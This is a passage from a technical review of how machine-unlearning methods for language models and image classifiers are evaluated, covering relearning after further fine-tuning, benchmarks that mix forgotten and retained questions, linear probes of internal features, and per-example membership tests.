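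Better training data changed this comparison. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions and a wider range of retain questions, GradDiff left 4% of the facts known with a retain accuracy of 45.2%, better than NPO on both measures (12% and 39.8%). RMU still left all the facts known. However, Peleg and colleagues had chosen the settings on this same topic. When they removed four topics one after another from the same Llama model, GradDiff left 38% of the facts known and NPO left 29%. On a Ministral model, GradDiff left 6% and NPO left 36%.

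### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR, which is unrelated to the unlearning method also called BLUR in the SAUL comparison. Some of the benchmark's prompts join a question from the forget set to one from the retain set, such as a Harry Potter question followed by one about another fantasy series. The score measures lost utility rather than leaked knowledge, because it is the word overlap between the unlearned model's answer and the original model's answer to the retain question alone.

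Overlap fell sharply for every method. On WMDP, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for gradient ascent and from 0.19 to 0.06 for NPO, so gradient ascent's small lead disappeared. Part of the drop may come from joining the questions. In a printed example, the original model answers the forget question first and has room for only the beginning of the other answer. The original model's score on the joined questions would show how large this effect is, but it isn't reported.

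BLUR also includes ordinary MMLU questions in which a term from the forget set replaces one of the wrong options. With this change, RMU's accuracy dropped from 61.0% to 49.7%, while that of the control, gradient ascent, rose slightly from 57.8% to 58.5%. RMU went from leading by about three points to trailing by almost nine.

A likely explanation is that RMU disrupts the model's activations on forget-set text, so a single term from that text may disrupt them for a whole question. Peleg and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their RMU model trained on direct questions. Any prompt containing the capitalized word "Challenger" disrupted the model, even a question about how to spell it, but lowercase "challenger" did not.

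### Further harmless training

A developer may fine-tune a model again after unlearning, for reasons unrelated to the forget set. If this brings the forgotten knowledge back, the unlearning was not durable.

Doshi and Stickland tested this by training their unlearned models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Accuracy returned to within about a point of the original model's or slightly above it, as the last column of their results shows. In most cases, 100 steps were enough. A model is unlikely to learn biology and cyber-security from scratch from so little general text, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. The training also removed nearly all the differences between LLMU and RMU.

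Hu and colleagues varied how closely the new text was related to the forget set. For Harry Potter, they used text about the main character that didn't contain the answers, general text about wizards and magic, and Lorem Ipsum, which is meaningless filler text. The scores measure overlap with the original model's answers to the forget questions.

| Method | Before further training | After text about the character | After text about magic | After Lorem Ipsum |
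|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |

SCRUB started well ahead of gradient ascent but fell slightly behind after training on Lorem Ipsum, which contains nothing about Harry Potter. Its low starting score may have come partly from damage to the model. Its answers to the forget questions had a perplexity of 14.0, compared with 1.8 for gradient ascent, and further training may simply have made the text more normal. Hu and colleagues state that relearning raised the score for every method and dataset, but on RWKU, a set of questions about famous people, training on Lorem Ipsum lowered the score for all three methods.

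Peleg and colleagues used the retain set to test durability. They took models that had already unlearned a topic and trained them for ten more passes on the retain questions to measure how much of the forgetting this training undid. The retain-set fine-tuning control uses the same operation but starts from the original model, to measure how much forgetting the training causes.

Before this extra training, none of the 25 facts on the Challenger topic were known under either of two versions of JensUn++, so a standard test would have rated them equal. Afterwards, 16% of the facts were known under the full version and 44% under a version without the rule for balancing the forget and retain losses. The second version also needed a much higher learning rate to forget the facts, which may have contributed to the difference. When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics at once, JensUn++ had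 the lowest percentage of known facts after further training in all three models (Llama, Ministral and Qwen3.5-9B). They did not run retain-set fine-tuning as a baseline.

A retain-set fine-tuning baseline would be informative because the durability test just continues its training, so its forget score should stay about the same or keep falling. If the new method's score rises to the baseline's level during the test, the forget term had only a temporary effect.

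Extra training can raise even a retrained model's forget score if the new text teaches it something relevant, so a rise does not always mean that unlearning failed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reported such a rise on *TOFU* for a model that had never seen the questions. Where a retrained model exists, it should receive the same extra training as the unlearned model. If both models' accuracy rises from 40% to 55%, the unlearned model has passed. If the unlearned model reaches 80% while the retrained model reaches only 55%, the unlearned model probably still held information that the retrained model lacked.

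None of these three relearning studies makes this comparison. Hu and colleagues leave *TOFU* out of their relearning test, although it is the only one of their four datasets for which retraining a reference model takes little compute.

### Internal representations

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) compares unlearned image classifiers with retrained models, using a linear probe to test their internal features. The probe replaces the network's last layer with a new one trained on all the classes, including the forgotten one, while the other layers stay fixed. If the probe recognises the forgotten class, the network's features still separate that class from the others. The table shows the results of removing one class of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18.

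| Model | Retained classes, output (%) | Forgotten class, output (%) | Forgotten class, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 93.98 | 94.02 |
| Retrained | 94.74 | 0.00 | 77.35 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 94.26 | 47.67 | 89.71 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 | 0.00 | 67.09 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 | 0.00 | 74.79 |
| Random labels | 92.93 | 0.00 | 92.49 |
| SalUn | 93.19 | 0.00 | 92.57 |

SalUn beat fine-tuning by almost 48 points on output accuracy but was about three points worse under the probe. NegGrad+ still did much better than fine-tuning, but it scored ten points below the retrained model. SCRUB came closest to the retrained model.

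The probe on the retrained model reached 77% accuracy on the forgotten class, even though the model had never been trained on that class. Features such as shapes and textures, which a network learns from other classes, also help to distinguish new ones. On one class of CIFAR-100, the probe scored higher on the retrained model (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%). High probe accuracy is therefore evidence of failed unlearning only if it exceeds the probe's accuracy on the retrained model.

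Gao and colleagues use neural collapse to explain the gap between what the network outputs and what a probe detects. In neural collapse, which occurs late in training, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards this average. After unlearning, the forgotten class's cluster often remains, but the weights no longer point towards it. The network then never predicts the class, although a new last layer can still recognize it.

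Fine-tuning only the last layer on the retain set, a control called CF-1, reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept it at 93.20% on the other classes, matching full SalUn to within 0.01 points. CF-1 leaves all of the original model's features unchanged, so output accuracy alone cannot show that a class-removal method does more than change the last layer. Such methods therefore need to be compared with CF-1 as well as with full fine-tuning.

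Gao and colleagues also propose setting the last layer's weights to the class averages as a remedy, so that the two cannot drift apart. They report that with this change, methods consistently get lower probe accuracy than retraining. Their CIFAR-10 results do not fully support this, because random labels and SalUn still scored about 85%. In any case, when the goal is data removal, a score far below the retrained model's would be a mismatch.

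### Individual examples

A probe for a whole class reveals little about whether one person's photograph still affects the model. Average membership scores can also hide the effect of a single photograph, so *Deep Unlearn* added U-LiRA, an attack that tests each example separately. Gao and colleagues ran no membership tests because they consider them irrelevant to forgetting a class.

Luo and colleagues examined how well a per-example test detects deletions known to have happened. They trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of pets and aircraft, including models retrained without one chosen image. For each chosen image, they tested whether a membership attack could tell the model retrained without it from models trained on it, while limiting false alarms.

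The attack missed many of these exact deletions, even where its average AUC was better than chance. For 7.8% of the target images in one dataset, the attack succeeded only when it used internal features that the last layer ignores. For one of these images, the retrained model differed by about five standard deviations from models that kept the image, but in a direction that had no effect on the output.

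The 7.8% may include some false alarms. If the paper used its default 5% limit on false alarms, a search through additional features would find a few apparent detections by chance. Retraining several models for each image would show which detections are repeatable. The main result still matters for a comparison with controls, because a test that cannot detect a deletion after full retraining cannot show that one approximate method deleted the image better than another.

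### How to read the outcomes

If a method still beats the controls under a stronger test, that is good evidence that its forget term changed more than the score on the original test. For example, NegGrad+ kept its lead over fine-tuning under the probe, although it overshot the retrained model.

If the advantage shrinks to the level of the fine-tuning control, as SalUn's did, the forget term probably affected only the output. Like a filter, such a change may be enough for a hosted model but not for one with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune the model or train a new last layer for it.

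A reversal, such as RMU's on the altered MMLU questions, means that the standard test gave the wrong ranking for that use. The researcher should first check that both methods still work under the new conditions, because a damaged model can resist rewording by answering every question badly. Small gaps can also mislead, since a four-point gap on one SUITE topic corresponds to a single fact.

The researcher should choose the stronger tests before seeing any results and report the results of every test. With ten rewordings and three kinds of extra training, a new method is likely to outscore the baselines on at least one test by chance.

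### What the tests cannot show

A model can pass every available test and still retain the forget set's influence, because each test measures only some features of the model. Luo and colleagues show this with the largest version of their colour and shape task, which has 16 colours and 16 shapes. They retrained the model without one combination at a time and tried to identify the missing one from 1,020 output samples. Counting colours and shapes separately never identified a deletion reliably, because removing a red circle lowers the count of red just as much as removing a red triangle. Counting whole combinations in the same samples identified all 256 deletions.

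They also prove a limit on how few features a test can use. Suppose a test assigns each of n possible deletions its own score, calculated as a weighted sum of d shared features. Let ρ be the largest score that a different deletion can produce, as a fraction of the score for the right one. Then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

The separate counts give 30 independent features. With n = 256, ρ must then be at least 17.2%, so some wrong deletions will always produce a noticeable score. In the experiment, the largest wrong score averaged 77.5% of the right one with separate counts and 0.4% with whole combinations. The lower limit on ρ applies only to weighted sums, and having enough features does not guarantee a good test.

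Partial deletion is harder to rule out. Suppose a user asks for photographs 1 and 2 to be deleted, but the test responds only to photograph 1. It will give a high score when photographs 1 and 3 are gone, even though photograph 2 is still in the training data. Comparing the deletion of photographs 1 and 2 with the deletion of 3 and 4 won't reveal this flaw, because the test correctly gives the first a high score and the second a low one.

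Luo and colleagues checked this for all 120 pairs from a set of 16 combinations. When they compared each request only with deletions that shared no members with it, every pair had a score that kept wrong responses below 25%. When they included deletions that shared one member with the request, no pair had such a score. Before relying on a test for a request to delete 100 photographs, a researcher should therefore also try it on models retrained with only 50 or 90 of them removed.
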